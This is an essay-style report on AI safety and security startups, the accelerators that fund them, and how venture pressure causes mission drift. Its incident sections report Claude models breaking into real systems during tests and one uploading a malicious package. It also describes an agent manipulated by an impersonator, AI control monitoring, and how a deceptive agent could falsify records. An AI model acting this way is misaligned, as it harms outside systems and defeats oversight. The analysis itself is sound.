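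Andon runs real businesses because it believes safety research needs evidence from the real world. In its August 2025 report, it said it wanted to expose problems before they could cause widespread harm. The results give that view some support. Andon has published failures that a company interested only in selling AI managers would have kept quiet, and Claude Fable 5.2's suspicions show why a simulation isn't enough. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) also describes turning the records of the shops and cafés into repeatable tests that other people could run on new models.

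Andon's own record gives less support to the claim about humans in the loop. When someone impersonated an Andon employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, no order went through, because a person had to approve the purchase. Human review also stopped an agent from emailing MIT about licensing algorithms for an imaginary client. Andon said in the same report that it would keep people in charge of high-stakes steps until it was certain its systems could withstand such tricks. Andon may think that businesses will eventually remove human reviewers to save money, so safety can't rely on them forever. That forecast is reasonable and justifies preparing for such businesses, but it doesn't necessarily justify building them.

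Critics see the projects largely as advertising. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, writes that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon, though he thinks it may also be a preview of ordinary workplaces. Much of the publicity makes autonomy sound more successful than it is. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in May, but the café was still losing money in September. In June, Petersson advised executives to let an AI run a copy of their company alongside the real one and see how close it came to replacing them. He guessed that AI could run a vending machine company now, a retailer like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five.

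Petersson also warned Inc. that developers are training models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. Both the warning and the sales pitch seem sincere. A test of how well AI can run a business also gives developers a target, and a demonstration that alarms some readers will persuade others to try using AI this way.

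In September 2026 Andon announced Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses. Pion lets other people hand a company over to AI agents with access to email, telephones and bank accounts. Andon says this will allow experiments in far more industries than it could enter itself. It admits that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and says that strong automatic monitoring must be in place first.

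Pion also changes who Andon's customers are. A laboratory pays for an evaluation to find out what its model does wrong. A shop owner who uses Pion mainly wants the shop to make money, and may not want Andon to publish Pion's mistakes. Selling to shops would solve the shortage of customers that Petersson described in his essay, but the new customers would be buying autonomy, with safety as one of its features. For now, Andon is offering Pion as a research preview with a waiting list.

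## Military and cybersecurity calls at Y Combinator, Google and CrowdStrike

Y Combinator had no call for safety companies when Andon Labs got in, but its partners regularly publish "requests for startups", short descriptions of products they want somebody to build. These have included military technology since 2024. Google and the security company CrowdStrike run programmes for cybersecurity startups. Unlike Clifford, who began with dangers to the world and looked for companies that might reduce them, these organisers begin with armies and businesses that already want to buy protection.

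### A request for drone defence

In late April 2026, Y Combinator published its requests for the summer batch, including one by partner Tyler Bosmeny for companies that can stop drone swarms. According to UrbanGeekz's *Y Combinator Reveals 15 Startup Ideas It Wants Founders to Build* (2026), he starts with an attack in which cheap drones knocked out an Amazon data centre. A Patriot missile costs $3 million, as much as 6,000 small attack drones at $500 each.

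That comparison is a little unfair, because the Patriot is built to stop aircraft and missiles. IMPACT Drones, a company in the summer batch, gives a more realistic comparison of more than $1 million per shot against drones that cost $30,000. The defender still spends at least 33 times as much as the attacker.

Bosmeny suggests interceptors that can stop 50 drones at once, aerosols that foul their rotors, and software that combines data from all of a site's sensors into a single picture. He expects the winners to look "more like Cloudflare than Raytheon", as quoted in VC Cafe's *Requests for Startups* (2026). Cloudflare sells subscriptions to a service that protects websites from floods of hostile traffic, while Raytheon makes the Patriot missile system. A subscription business can grow much faster than one that depends on military orders, which is presumably part of the appeal for investors.

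The market is large. The US Department of Defense proposed spending more than $70 billion on drones and defences against them, according to The Next Web's *Y Combinator built its empire on software*. The Next Web reports that defence startups raised $49.1 billion in 2025, while Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) gives $9.6 billion, probably because the two count different kinds of company. Both call 2025 a record, and by Tech Times' count startups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026.

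Bosmeny's request came out days before the application deadline, too late to inspire many new companies for that batch. Y Combinator had also funded three counter-drone companies in the spring: Arlo Industries, Surtr Defense Systems and 9 Mothers. The request therefore mostly encouraged founders who were already building this kind of technology. It may have more influence on later batches and on other investors, since VC Cafe points out that investors tend to copy one another.

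### Interceptors, missiles and letters of intent

Military companies are still a small part of Y Combinator. Ryuta Hamamoto, who works at a Japanese consultancy, classified nine of the 236 companies in the summer batch as defence and seven as security (Hamamoto, 2026, *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026*).

Y Combinator's Fall 2026 batch shows how wide the defence category is. Keres builds an unmanned jet called the Garmur, which takes off when sensors detect an attack, destroys drones or cruise missiles, and lands to fly again. Polemos Industries builds guided ballistic missiles. The Garmur is useful mainly against weapons already launched, whereas an army can use a ballistic missile to start an attack. Although the missile might deter a war and strong enough defences might encourage one, Keres comes much closer to Buterin's idea of defence. Y Combinator funds both companies and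 doesn't require either to meet his standard.

A third company in the batch, Streamline Systems, makes a navigation module that works without satellites. Both delivery drones and attack drones could use it when GPS fails. Jamming satellite signals is one of the cheaper ways to stop a drone, so if Streamline succeeds, it will make drones harder to stop for the counter-drone companies, in which Y Combinator also owns shares.

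Y Combinator (2026) describes about two dozen defence companies in its directory. Nine mainly detect or stop drones and missiles. The rest include Seeing Systems, which builds strike drones, and Greypoint Industries, whose drone swarm locates jammers, command posts and drone operators by their radio signals. Isengard Industries wants to help allied countries mass-produce both strike weapons and counter-drone systems. Mutable Tactics, the British drone software company, would fit easily among these companies.

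Several companies report large totals in letters of intent, which are rarely binding. Vernius Systems, which makes cheap radars that guide interceptors, reports more than $580 million, IMPACT reports $180 million, and Edgerun, which makes exoskeletons for soldiers, reports $150 million. 9 Mothers reports $1.6 million in sales to the US military, which is much better evidence of demand. There is less evidence that the products work. Perseus Defense carried out over 30 live-fire tests of its small guided missile in eight weeks but doesn't give the number of hits.

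### What Y Combinator has not asked for

Y Combinator does not seem to have ever published a request that named AI safety or biological defence, though a few came close. In 2018 it asked for safeguards against fake video. In 2020 it asked for Covid-19 tests, treatments, hospital equipment and monitoring, which would help in a pandemic that had already started. In 2024 it asked for tools that explain the decisions of AI models, and in 2025 for ways to monitor and debug groups of AI agents.

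The 11 Winter 2027 requests in Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups* don't mention weapons either. They include robots made in America, parts for data centres and faster building permits. The request closest to security is for companies that bring advanced AI to defence contractors, hospitals and nuclear plants that keep their data off the internet. Running a model offline protects the data from outsiders, but it also prevents the model's maker from seeing what the model is doing, so the customer has to notice any misbehaviour without the maker's help.

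Y Combinator says its requests cover only a fraction of what it funds, so the gap matters mostly to founders still looking for an idea. They will learn from the list that power transformers are in short supply, but not that nobody is selling cheap pathogen detectors.

### Google: 33 companies, eight of them for AI

Google's programme is closer to a conference than to an accelerator. Google for Startups' *Gemini Startup Forum* (2026) describes a two-day, in-person event where young cybersecurity companies meet Google's AI and security specialists to plan how to use AI in their products. It mentions no investment. Google announced the first 33 companies in July 2026 and scheduled the event for September.

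*Google backs 33 cybersecurity startups in AI shift* (Mitchell, 2026) sorts the companies into six groups. Eight work on the security and governance of AI agents, and the other 25 sell more conventional security, such as protection for cloud systems, laptops and application code.

Between six and ten of the companies secure AI, depending on how strictly one counts. Of the eight counted as securing AI, six watch or restrict what agents do. Unbound Security, for example, monitors the commands that coding agents type and blocks those a given user isn't allowed to run. The other two are Mirror Security, which lets companies run AI on encrypted data, and XOR, which makes training material that teaches models to find and fix security flaws. A looser count would add Glow, which monitors agents along with other software, and Arcjet, whose developer tools include a defence against planted instructions.

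Many of the others use AI without protecting it. COGNNA, Mate Security and TandemTrace defend ordinary company networks with AI agents that investigate security alerts, so that overworked analysts see fewer false alarms. The term "AI security startups" can mean companies that protect AI or companies that use it for security, and in this cohort it would usually mean the latter.

### CrowdStrike: 35 companies and an overlap

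CrowdStrike runs its accelerator with Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA. The third programme, which was free and lasted eight weeks, began in January 2026 with 35 companies. The organisers judged applicants on their technology, founders and commercial potential, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AWS, CrowdStrike & NVIDIA back 35 AI security startups* (2026). Five finalists would pitch at a large security conference in San Francisco and might receive money from CrowdStrike's investment fund.

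SecurityBrief UK names 34 of the companies without describing their products, but the seven that also got into Google's programme can be classified. Capsule Security and Evoke Security protect agents, while Huskeys, Jazz, Mate Security, QIZ Security and Synqly sell conventional products. Two out of seven is close to the proportion at Google, though companies accepted by both programmes may not be typical.

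Within six months, Google also chose a fifth of the companies that CrowdStrike had chosen in January. Good judges already recognise these startups, which would probably have found customers anyway. The organisers benefit too, because a security startup that builds on Amazon's cloud or Google's models brings its own customers with it.

### Agents in Melbourne, robots in Palo Alto

Startmate, a general accelerator for Australia and New Zealand, had no security theme for its Winter 2026 cohort, yet the first thing it stressed when presenting the 16 companies was the need to make AI agents safe and trustworthy. Three of the companies work on this (Grife, 2026, *Meet our Winter '26 Accelerator Cohort*).

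Coco, in Melbourne, blocks actions that a business hasn't approved. Suppose an agent at a bank is about to pay out a loan. Ordinary permission software only checks that the agent is allowed to make payments. Coco also checks the current state of the bank's systems, and stops the payment if there is a fraud alert on the account. This catches mistakes as well as attacks, so it is closer to AI safety than most products in these cohorts. It would be less useful against an agent that deliberately deceives people, because the agent could falsify the records Coco checks.

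SecurityBreak, from Brisbane, detects attacks on AI systems and explains them to a company's security staff. Its founder, Thomas Roccia, has worked at Microsoft and McAfee. Ansight, also from Brisbane, lets coding agents look inside a running app to see if their changes worked. This should reduce bugs, but the agent is checking its own work, and an overseer would want someone else to check it.

SafeWorld was in the sixth cohort of speedrun, an accelerator run by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The company has six employees in Palo Alto and describes its purpose as "Making robots safe", according to Andreessen Horowitz's *Ding Zhao*, a profile of a co-founder who is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It has published little there about how it does this. Speedrun's first requests for the next cohort did not mention safety. One partner wanted software that runs a small company's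 finances and sales for its founder, with direct access to bank accounts and inboxes.

### Why demand grew in 2026

Some of the demand followed the spread of AI agents rather than the year's well-known incidents. CrowdStrike picked its cohort before any of those incidents, and Google opened applications in February.

Attacks then became easier. In the spring, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, and companies rushed to find tools to protect themselves. For *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) interviewed founders about the change that September, in a week when a hack involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had alarmed the industry. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the computing company Modal, told them that a vulnerable system could now be hacked in a few hours.

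Models had also started making unintended break-ins to real systems. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models did this during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

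On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would face more obstacles, including finding a model that doesn't refuse. The result came too late to explain the demand in 2026, but it gives companies a good reason to keep spending.

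AI has also made defence cheaper. Jean-Denis Greze, who co-founded the AI assistant company Town, told Dotan and colleagues that constant security monitoring used to cost more than it was worth but no longer does. Another founder said many of the flaws the new tools find are in old systems. Once companies have repaired those, spending could fall again, which would hurt startups that raised money at the peak. Spending could also rise, because each stronger model may find flaws the previous one missed.

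In November, The Information (2026) wrote that investors were "paying up" for startups that promise to keep defenders ahead of attackers, and that this had shaped its annual list of the 50 most promising startups.

### A cybersecurity problem, or something else

Dotan and colleagues argue that anyone who doesn't build frontier models or make policy can treat the whole dispute over AI risk as a cybersecurity problem. The founders they spoke to were concerned about cybersecurity, whatever probability they put on catastrophe. A week of conversations with founders is weak evidence about the industry, but the accelerators' cohorts are consistent with it. Google, CrowdStrike and Y Combinator have together backed dozens of security companies, hardly any of which address the possibility that people lose control of AI.

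This is sensible advice for a startup, because a bank will pay to keep intruders out this year whether or not it has a view on superintelligence. But it is an incomplete description of the risk. Anthropic's incidents involved no attacker, which is the most worrying thing about them. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and recklessly carried on with their tasks. Better security at the companies they entered might have kept the models out, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do, and a more capable model might have found another way in. Only the laboratory that trains a model can fix this behaviour, and none of the 33 companies at Google's forum sells a way to do it.

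The laboratories have become competitors. OpenAI held a separate session on cybersecurity when it launched Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has been pitching AI defence to electricity companies. Dotan and colleagues expect security to become a major business for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and suspect that the companies' cautious and commercially ambitious employees can agree on this plan. They also note the irony of buying protection from the companies whose models made it necessary.

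Startups that search for security weaknesses are the most exposed to customers doing the work themselves with AI models. Modal already uses AI models to replace some of its expensive security consultants, and a company that can do this has less need of Alt or Nordsnipe, two members of Google's cohort whose agents test customers' defences. Google invites founders to influence Gemini by giving feedback directly to the people who build it, but Google also sells security, so a founder may be helping a rival.

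Companies that supervise agents have a better chance of staying independent. A business may use agents from three laboratories and want one system to monitor them all. It may also prefer that the firm judging an agent's behaviour is not the one that sold the agent.

### Who gets the protection

Every product in these programmes is sold as protecting its buyer, but how much it protects anyone else varies widely. The judgements in the table are based on the companies' descriptions of their products.

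| Company | Product | Likely buyers | Who else gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT Drones | Interceptors kept at the site they guard | Airports, power grids, data centres, military bases | Passengers and people who depend on the electricity |
| Revelum | Finds deepfake fraud and gets its websites taken down | Organisations that fraudsters impersonate | People the fraud would have reached |
| Prowler | Open-source checks for badly configured cloud systems | Businesses that use cloud computing | Anyone who uses the open-source version |
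| Coco | Blocks unapproved actions by AI agents | Banks, hospitals and other businesses | Their customers and patients |
| Bold Security | Stops data leaking from employees' devices | Employers | People whose data the employer holds |
| Huskeys | Tunes a website's firewall | Website owners | Visitors whom the firewall would have blocked by mistake |
| Conntour | Searches video from security cameras and drones | Government agencies | Depends on the agency |

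Revelum has perhaps the clearest public benefit among the cybersecurity companies. When it gets a fraudulent site taken down, nobody can fall for that site, including people who have never heard of Revelum. By contrast, a company that buys protection for its own network may only divert the attacker to another company with weaker defences, leaving the number of victims unchanged. Revelum also works on the problem of fake media that Clifford asked about in 2024.

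Drone defence at a power station protects everyone who uses the power, while at a data centre it mostly protects the owner and its customers. People living near either site take on some risk from falling debris, because IMPACT's interceptor stops a drone by ramming it. Perseus considers existing counter-drone systems too dangerous to use in the United States.

Conntour's software lets one person monitor thousands of cameras and search them in plain language, such as for a man with tattoos on his left arm. The police could use it to find a bomber before he strikes or everyone who attended a protest. Its benefit to the public depends on laws and courts, which Conntour doesn't control.

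The label "security" is even broader. Y Combinator (2025) lists security companies such as Cinder, which helps online platforms find and remove abuse, and Canix, which helps cannabis growers comply with regulations.

Laws can bring the interests of buyers and the public closer together. Refractal, one of the eight agent companies in Google's cohort, checks each action an agent takes against the customer's policies and European regulations, and keeps a record that is hard to falsify. A business that might never otherwise have paid for such a record will pay if a regulator can ask to see it.

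## Specialist programmes as an alternative

A few smaller programmes start from a danger and accept only people who want to reduce it, whereas Google, CrowdStrike and Y Combinator start from what customers will pay for. Seldon Lab in San Francisco is the most like a general accelerator. Finn Metz, who has worked in venture capital and private equity, runs it with Esben Kran, who co-founded Apart Research. Apart hosted the 2025 def/acc hackathon with BlueDot. Seldon takes companies working on AI security and AI assurance (producing evidence that an AI system does what its maker says it does).

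### How Seldon picks problems and pays for them

Seldon's second batch offered up to $500,000 per startup and three months in San Francisco, with office space, weekly events and introductions to customers. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's summary, *Request For Startups, AI Security*, the programme sought five to ten teams working on topics such as interpretability, controls on AI chips, mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified, protection for civilian infrastructure, and insurance against AI failures. Some of these already have buyers, but others, such as chip controls, need government demand first.

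Seldon also advises founders on their "theory of change", the steps by which a product is supposed to reduce a risk. Before the first batch, Seldon promised in *Developing the Future of AI Safety Acceleration* that each startup would track its effect on AI safety alongside its business results. Clifford announced nothing like this for his cohort. When Seldon Labs, the company behind the programme, later described the first batch to funders, however, it listed money raised, contracts signed and press articles but gave no safety measurements.

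The programme is itself a for-profit company. In the year before the second batch, it received $53,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, plus donated goods and services and private investment. Investing the maximum in six startups would cost $3 million, so grants on that scale could cover very little of it. Even the batch's backers on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, were buying a SAFE in Seldon. Seldon therefore needs some of its companies to grow very large, just as Entrepreneurs First does. BlueDot Impact offered an online session about the programme, *Inside Seldon Lab*, to teach founders "how to position defensive tech for venture-scale outcomes".

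### What Seldon added to its first batch

The first batch, in 2025, was an invitation-only pilot, according to Seldon's *Build the Future of AI Safety*. It included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon says the batch raised over $10 million and sold to xAI and Anthropic.

Those results would be impressive for founders starting from nothing, but Andon had already been through Y Combinator, and Anthropic was probably its first customer. On Seldon's funding page, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who works in AI safety, asked what the programme had added. Kran gave several answers:

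- Seldon kept out a "predatory" investor who, he thought, might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission within two years. He considered this the biggest risk.
- It made the difference to Workshop Labs' funding round, which he said the company had reported independently.
- It brought at least $565,000 of direct investment into the companies' rounds that they would not otherwise have had.
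- It helped companies re-incorporate as public benefit corporations and write AI safety into their legal purpose.
- It influenced products and hiring, including changes of business model.

The $565,000 is under 6% of the $10 million. Seldon's full contribution may be much larger, since Kran doesn't give the size of Workshop Labs' round, but this evidence doesn't support crediting the programme with most of the $10 million. The 40% is a guess about something that didn't happen. Still, a safety company might not get help elsewhere with turning away a bad investor. A partner at a general accelerator would notice an investor who offered poor terms, but might not object to one who offered good terms and wanted the company to drop its safety work.

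Kran also conceded that Seldon had less effect on the companies' strategic direction, because the founders had strong and usually good opinions. Specialist advice about which problem to work on is supposed to be the main advantage of such a programme. For founders who already know a lot about AI safety, this advice may matter less than help with investors.

Workshop Labs shows that a company's legal purpose does little to determine what it builds. It set out to give people private AI models of their own, which comes close to Clifford's question about how people can keep control over their lives once AI is powerful. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, has since bought the company. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced a model with 975 billion parameters that anyone can download and adapt. This also gives people AI they can control, but it lets a malicious user remove the safeguards.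 A charter that promises to benefit the public could be used to defend either approach, and after a sale the new owner decides between them.

### Lucid Computing: proof of where an AI runs

Lucid Computing has found both a commercial buyer and a safety purpose for its technology, which proves where and how an AI system ran. For example, a European hospital might have to keep patient records in Europe but want to use an AI model in the cloud. Normally it would have to trust the cloud company's contract, but Lucid's product lets it check where the model ran.

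The check on location relies on the speed of light. Lucid contributes to an open standard of this kind, called Sovereignty Certificates, according to MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers. In outline, such a check works like this:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key locked inside its hardware, and sends it back.
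3. The server measures how long the reply took. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds puts the chip at most 600 kilometres away.

A chip in Shanghai would need at least 59 milliseconds to answer a server in Frankfurt, some 8,800 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if somebody has extracted its key and is answering from another machine. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away.

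Lucid uses signed fingerprints of software, like those in Fifty Years' design for protecting model weights, to show what the chip is running. Customers can check the signatures directly with AMD, Intel or Nvidia, but they compare each fingerprint with a list that Lucid publishes. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* therefore goes slightly too far when it states, "Don't even take our word for it." According to the same guide, a fingerprint doesn't prove that the software does what it is supposed to do, or that it is still running a minute later.

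The safety purpose is to make rules about AI chips enforceable. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips, but *Location Verification for AI Chips* points out that regulators cannot reliably track where the chips end up. An international agreement to slow down AI would be even harder to enforce. Each country would want to know that the others' data centres were only running finished models, not training stronger ones, but none would want inspectors reading its secrets.

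Lucid is building a small test of this at a government-funded research institute in Europe, using two servers with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total. The operator declares what the chips are doing, and Lucid's devices compare the declaration with the chips' electricity use, the network traffic and the fingerprint of the loaded model. The institute's security experts then try to cheat, for example by faking the power readings or moving a chip. They write the test plan without showing it to Lucid, and both sides agree before testing starts to publish the results even if they are bad.

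This is the kind of trial that Moulange wanted for defensive tools, but Lucid Computing gives the project 18 months and the results are still to come. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* calls the design "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It says that nobody knows how to extend the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system can't detect chips that a country has hidden.

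The commercial danger for Lucid is that Nvidia will supply the location check itself. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that advanced chips stay where they are allowed to be. That would create many buyers at once, but Nvidia could serve a lot of them with its own software. Lucid's best argument is its independence from Nvidia, since a government may not want the seller of the chips to certify where they went.

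Philanthropists are also interested. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invites proposals for similar technology, with a preference for methods that work on existing chips. Since Nvidia and grant-makers are both involved, someone would probably have built a location check without Lucid. The adversarial testbed is a more distinctive contribution.

The Chip Security Act would not create buyers for Buterin's switch-off chip. The Act's supporters stress that it doesn't require a kill switch, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the relevant clause.

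### Six more teams

Seldon held its second demo day in San Francisco on 16 April 2026, with six teams. In the invitation, Seldon Lab named four of them (0labs, Weavemind, Gutenberg and Luthien) and described the batch's work without matching products to companies. One product was automatic cyber defence for critical infrastructure. Another, for observing AI systems, supposedly did better than Opus, Anthropic's large model, at 1% of the cost, but the lab did not specify the test in the invitation. If the claim holds for realistic misbehaviour, a company that can afford to check one agent action in 100 could check them all for the same money.

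Luthien works on AI control, which means designing safeguards that still hold if the AI system is trying to get around them. For instance, a developer might have a weaker but trusted model inspect a stronger model's code before anyone runs it. None of the four candidates from Clifford's cohort works this directly on the risk of losing control of AI. Luthien had earlier gone through Catalyze Impact, another specialist incubator, which also supports teams that expect to become non-profits.

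Metz and Kran told funders how the second batch might fail. Good founders could choose jobs at AI laboratories instead, or Seldon could have too few staff to help as much as it had the first time. The batch's six teams are near the bottom of the range they wanted, though they may also have been selective. They also warned that some companies might drift away from problems that matter for safety despite Seldon's advice. In that case, they wrote, funders would still get several competent teams making "AI-security-adjacent tools".

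A donor who cares about catastrophic risk has little reason to pay for a few more competent security startups, because Google and CrowdStrike had dozens of them in their 2026 programmes.

### The Safe AI Fund

Geoff Ralston, who was president of Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022, spoke at Seldon's second demo day. His Safe AI Fund has no batches. It invests $100,000 in a startup on a SAFE with a $10 million cap, which buys about 1% of the company if later investors accept that value. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston promised weekly office hours with each company and suggested products ranging from early warning of new pathogens to software for negotiating treaties.

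He also coaches the founders on their applications to Y Combinator (McKay, *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*). A founder can therefore take the fund's money first and a general accelerator's afterwards.

Ralston invests only in for-profit companies, including Lucid; the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents; and Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses from attacks. He compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible by making it trustworthy. But he accepts in *How profits can drive AI safety* that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work for some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. He wants public investment, international cooperation and more research to address those.

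Ralston is also helping to develop a "Bio Action Plan", a five-year, $2.5 billion programme against engineered pandemics. Its premise, according to MATS's *Geoff Ralston, Charlie Petty*, is that most of the defensive technology already exists but still needs fast, coordinated deployment. If so, founding another sensor company would do less good than getting somebody to buy and install existing ones.

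### Five days and a grant

BlueDot Impact's Incubator Week is for people who aren't sure they want to found anything. They normally come in pairs and spend five days in San Francisco, at BlueDot's expense, working on a real problem together. They study what could go wrong with AI, call experts, test possible remedies and pitch to BlueDot, which can give them a grant of up to $200,000 within two weeks.

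BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* says a non-profit is often the best form for AI safety work, and that the incentives for doing good and for growing a business align well only "in rare cases". Ralston takes nearly the opposite view, though both support safety founders and would fund some of the same people.

The alumni's work reflects the difference. One organisation tests whether leading AI models seek power or resist being shut down. Another tracks undeclared computing power to support treaties, something Lucid admits its own system can't do. A hospital has no reason to pay for a search for secret data centres in other countries, so this work needs a grant or a government contract.

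BlueDot reports 50 past participants and more than $10 million in outside funding. It does not say how much of the funding was grants, or whether a few organisations received most of it.

### General tracks and specialists compared

| Programme | Source of money | Equity taken | Who judges the safety case | Access to later investors | Can a team be a non-profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator | Its investors | 7% for $125,000, plus a $375,000 SAFE | Nobody in particular | Large demo day | Not on the standard deal |
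| Entrepreneurs First's def/acc cohort | Its investors | 8% for $125,000, plus a $125,000 SAFE | Clifford, with no separate test announced | Demo day for general venture investors | No, because it buys shares |
| 5050's AI track | Fifty Years, with ARIA in Britain | None | Participants, with mentors' advice | Fifty Years may invest | Yes, though it teaches people to start companies |
| Seldon Lab | Mainly private investors | Invests up to $500,000 for an unpublished share | Metz and Kran | Demo day and a network of over 40 investors and startups | It is designed for companies |
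| Safe AI Fund | Ralston's venture fund | About 1% for $100,000 | Ralston | His contacts, and coaching for Y Combinator | No |
| Incubator Week | BlueDot, which is philanthropic | None | BlueDot, with outside experts to consult | No demo day advertised | Yes, and often encouraged |

A general track's biggest advantage is reach. It can introduce safety companies to investors who have never thought about AI risk, and the idea of a safety company to founders who haven't either. Seldon and BlueDot mostly attract people who are already worried about it. However, a general track lacks a person whose job is to reject a promising business because its safety case is weak.

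Even a specialist has that power mainly at the start. Seldon can turn down an applicant, but after investing it can only give advice, and Kran says founders often prefer their own ideas. BlueDot doesn't need the companies it funds to grow, so it can support a team that plans to publish one important result and close down, which would be a failure for every investor in the table.

Founders can also use several programmes in turn. Andon went through Y Combinator and then Seldon, Lucid took part in Seldon and has money from Ralston, and Luthien went from Catalyze to Seldon. Adding up the programmes' successes would therefore count some companies twice. The judges are also connected. Ralston speaks at Seldon's events, BlueDot advertised Seldon's second batch, and Kran's research organisation ran a hackathon with BlueDot. These judges know far more about AI risk than most accelerator partners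 do, but they are a small group who work together, and Nielsen recommended independent judges.

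## How the need for large returns changes these companies

Most of the companies described so far have sold shares to investors who need a few very large successes. This need can harm safety work through selection, when investors don't fund an idea that would reduce a risk because they expect it to stay small. It can also do harm through drift, when a funded company moves towards products or customers that have less to do with the risk.

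Drift is easier to study than filtering at admissions, because anyone can compare what a company sells with what it promised at the start, while a rejected idea usually leaves no record. An accelerator that turned away every founder whose idea was hard to sell could truthfully report that none of its safety companies had drifted.

### Where the pressure acts

Commercial pressure can change a company at five points:

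1. Organisers decide who gets in. At Entrepreneurs First's hackathon, projects had to be venture-scalable as well as useful for safety.
2. Founders decide which idea to keep after the first few weeks. Andon Labs kept the one that brought in revenue three weeks after its pivot.
3. Founders choose what to show at demo day. HelmGuard described its deals but not how many attacks it had stopped.
4. Founders choose whom to sell to first. ChronosDx is aiming its sensor at cancer laboratories, not at agencies that watch for epidemics.
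5. Later funding rounds change who holds the votes. Luthien's founders gave their own shares extra votes so that investors couldn't soon outvote them.

Admission and the early weeks mostly cause selection, while customers and votes cause drift. Demo day can cause either, since founders who expect questions about revenue spend the weeks beforehand looking for it. The pressure doesn't always lead companies away from safety. Andon's founders began working on safety only after their first commercial idea failed.

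The need for large returns should select most strongly against companies that produce public goods. *Don't default to nonprofit*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that companies earn money only from goods they can withhold from people who don't pay, and only from users who can pay. Parakeet can cut off a customer who cancels, but a company that helps prevent a pandemic can't limit the benefit to its customers.

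Investors may also be wary of social purpose itself. In *Impact Investing and the Venture Capital Industry*, Zhang (2023) ran an experiment that gave venture investors an incentive to evaluate startups carefully, and linked their behaviour to their actual portfolios. The investors found startups with a social purpose harder to evaluate than similar startups without one, and expected them to be less profitable.

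Data on actual investments look more encouraging. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, studied every public benefit corporation in Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, and found that they raise venture money at twice the rate of traditional corporations. This doesn't contradict Zhang, whose investors compared similar startups, because the founders who choose this form may be unusually ambitious or well connected.

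Chen and Mezzanotti also found that investment in these companies rises when venture firms raise funds with a social aim. It falls when American states adopt policies against environmental and social investing, which restrict the institutions that supply the money. Some investors are therefore sympathetic, but a safety founder can't count on their support if the politics change.

### Evidence from other social enterprises

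The closest research to the accelerator cases is by Aguirre (2025), who spent more than five years doing fieldwork at six firms with a social purpose. Earlier researchers had mostly studied mature companies and blamed drift on bad governance, poor management, weak commitment or the threat of takeover. Aguirre argues that drift can start with the first funding, because venture capital directs a firm's attention to rapid growth and to an "exit", the sale or stock market listing that lets investors take their money out. Social goals then get less attention, even if nobody decides to abandon them. The study can show how this happens, but its sample is too small to estimate how often.

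Founders' language also changes after they raise venture money. *How venture capital funding changes an entrepreneur's digital…* used software to compare how American founders presented themselves online before and after, and found that they came to sound more confident and professional but less authentic. The loss of authenticity was greater among founders who had raised more. This is weak evidence of drift, because a founder can learn to talk like an executive and still build the same product.

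There is much better data on microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people. Many microfinance lenders began as charities and became companies with shareholders. *From NGOs to Banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2017) examined 66 of these conversions. The lenders' income as a share of the money they lent fell by 3.9 percentage points, which suggests that borrowers were paying lower interest. But the average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

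Researchers often treat larger loans as a sign of drift, since the poorest people borrow the least. Roy Mersland, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine that the lenders might have moved to richer clients, or that better funding might have let them give the same clients larger loans that fitted their needs.

Commercial pressure can also push lenders towards the poor. Cull, Morduch and Demirguc-Kunt (2013) found in *Banks and Microbanks* that microfinance lenders made smaller loans and reached more women where ordinary banks were more widespread. The pattern was particularly strong among lenders with commercial funding. Perhaps the banks took the better-off clients and the microfinance lenders had to look elsewhere. The finding is a correlation, though the researchers considered several other explanations.

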